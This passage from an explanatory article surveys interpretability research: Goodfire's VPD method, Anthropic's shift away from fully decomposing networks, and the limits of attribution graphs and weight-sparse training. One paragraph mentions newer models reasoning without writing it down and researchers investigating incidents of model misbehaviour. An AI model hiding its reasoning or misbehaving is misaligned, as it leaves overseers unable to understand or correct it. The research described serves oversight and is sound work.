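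Goodfire's researchers also regard description length as the right goal, but they doubt that they are measuring the right description. VPD searches for a short description of the weights each input needs, which may differ from a short description of the computation itself. The researchers say the field has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

### How close is a complete account?

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic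 Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also gives two reasons besides difficulty: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and researchers increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved. To investigate one incident, researchers may need to find only a few causal dependencies, so partial tools can be useful even if a full decomposition isn't achievable. When Anthropic released its software for attribution graphs in 2025, it said only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

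The results so far support Lindsey's assessment. Attribution graphs work on large models but leave parts of the computation unexplained. Weight-sparse training and VPD give more detailed accounts, but only of models far smaller than those in everyday use. Even in Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model, the circuit for the word "her" had 150 parts, and the researchers did not try to explain them all.
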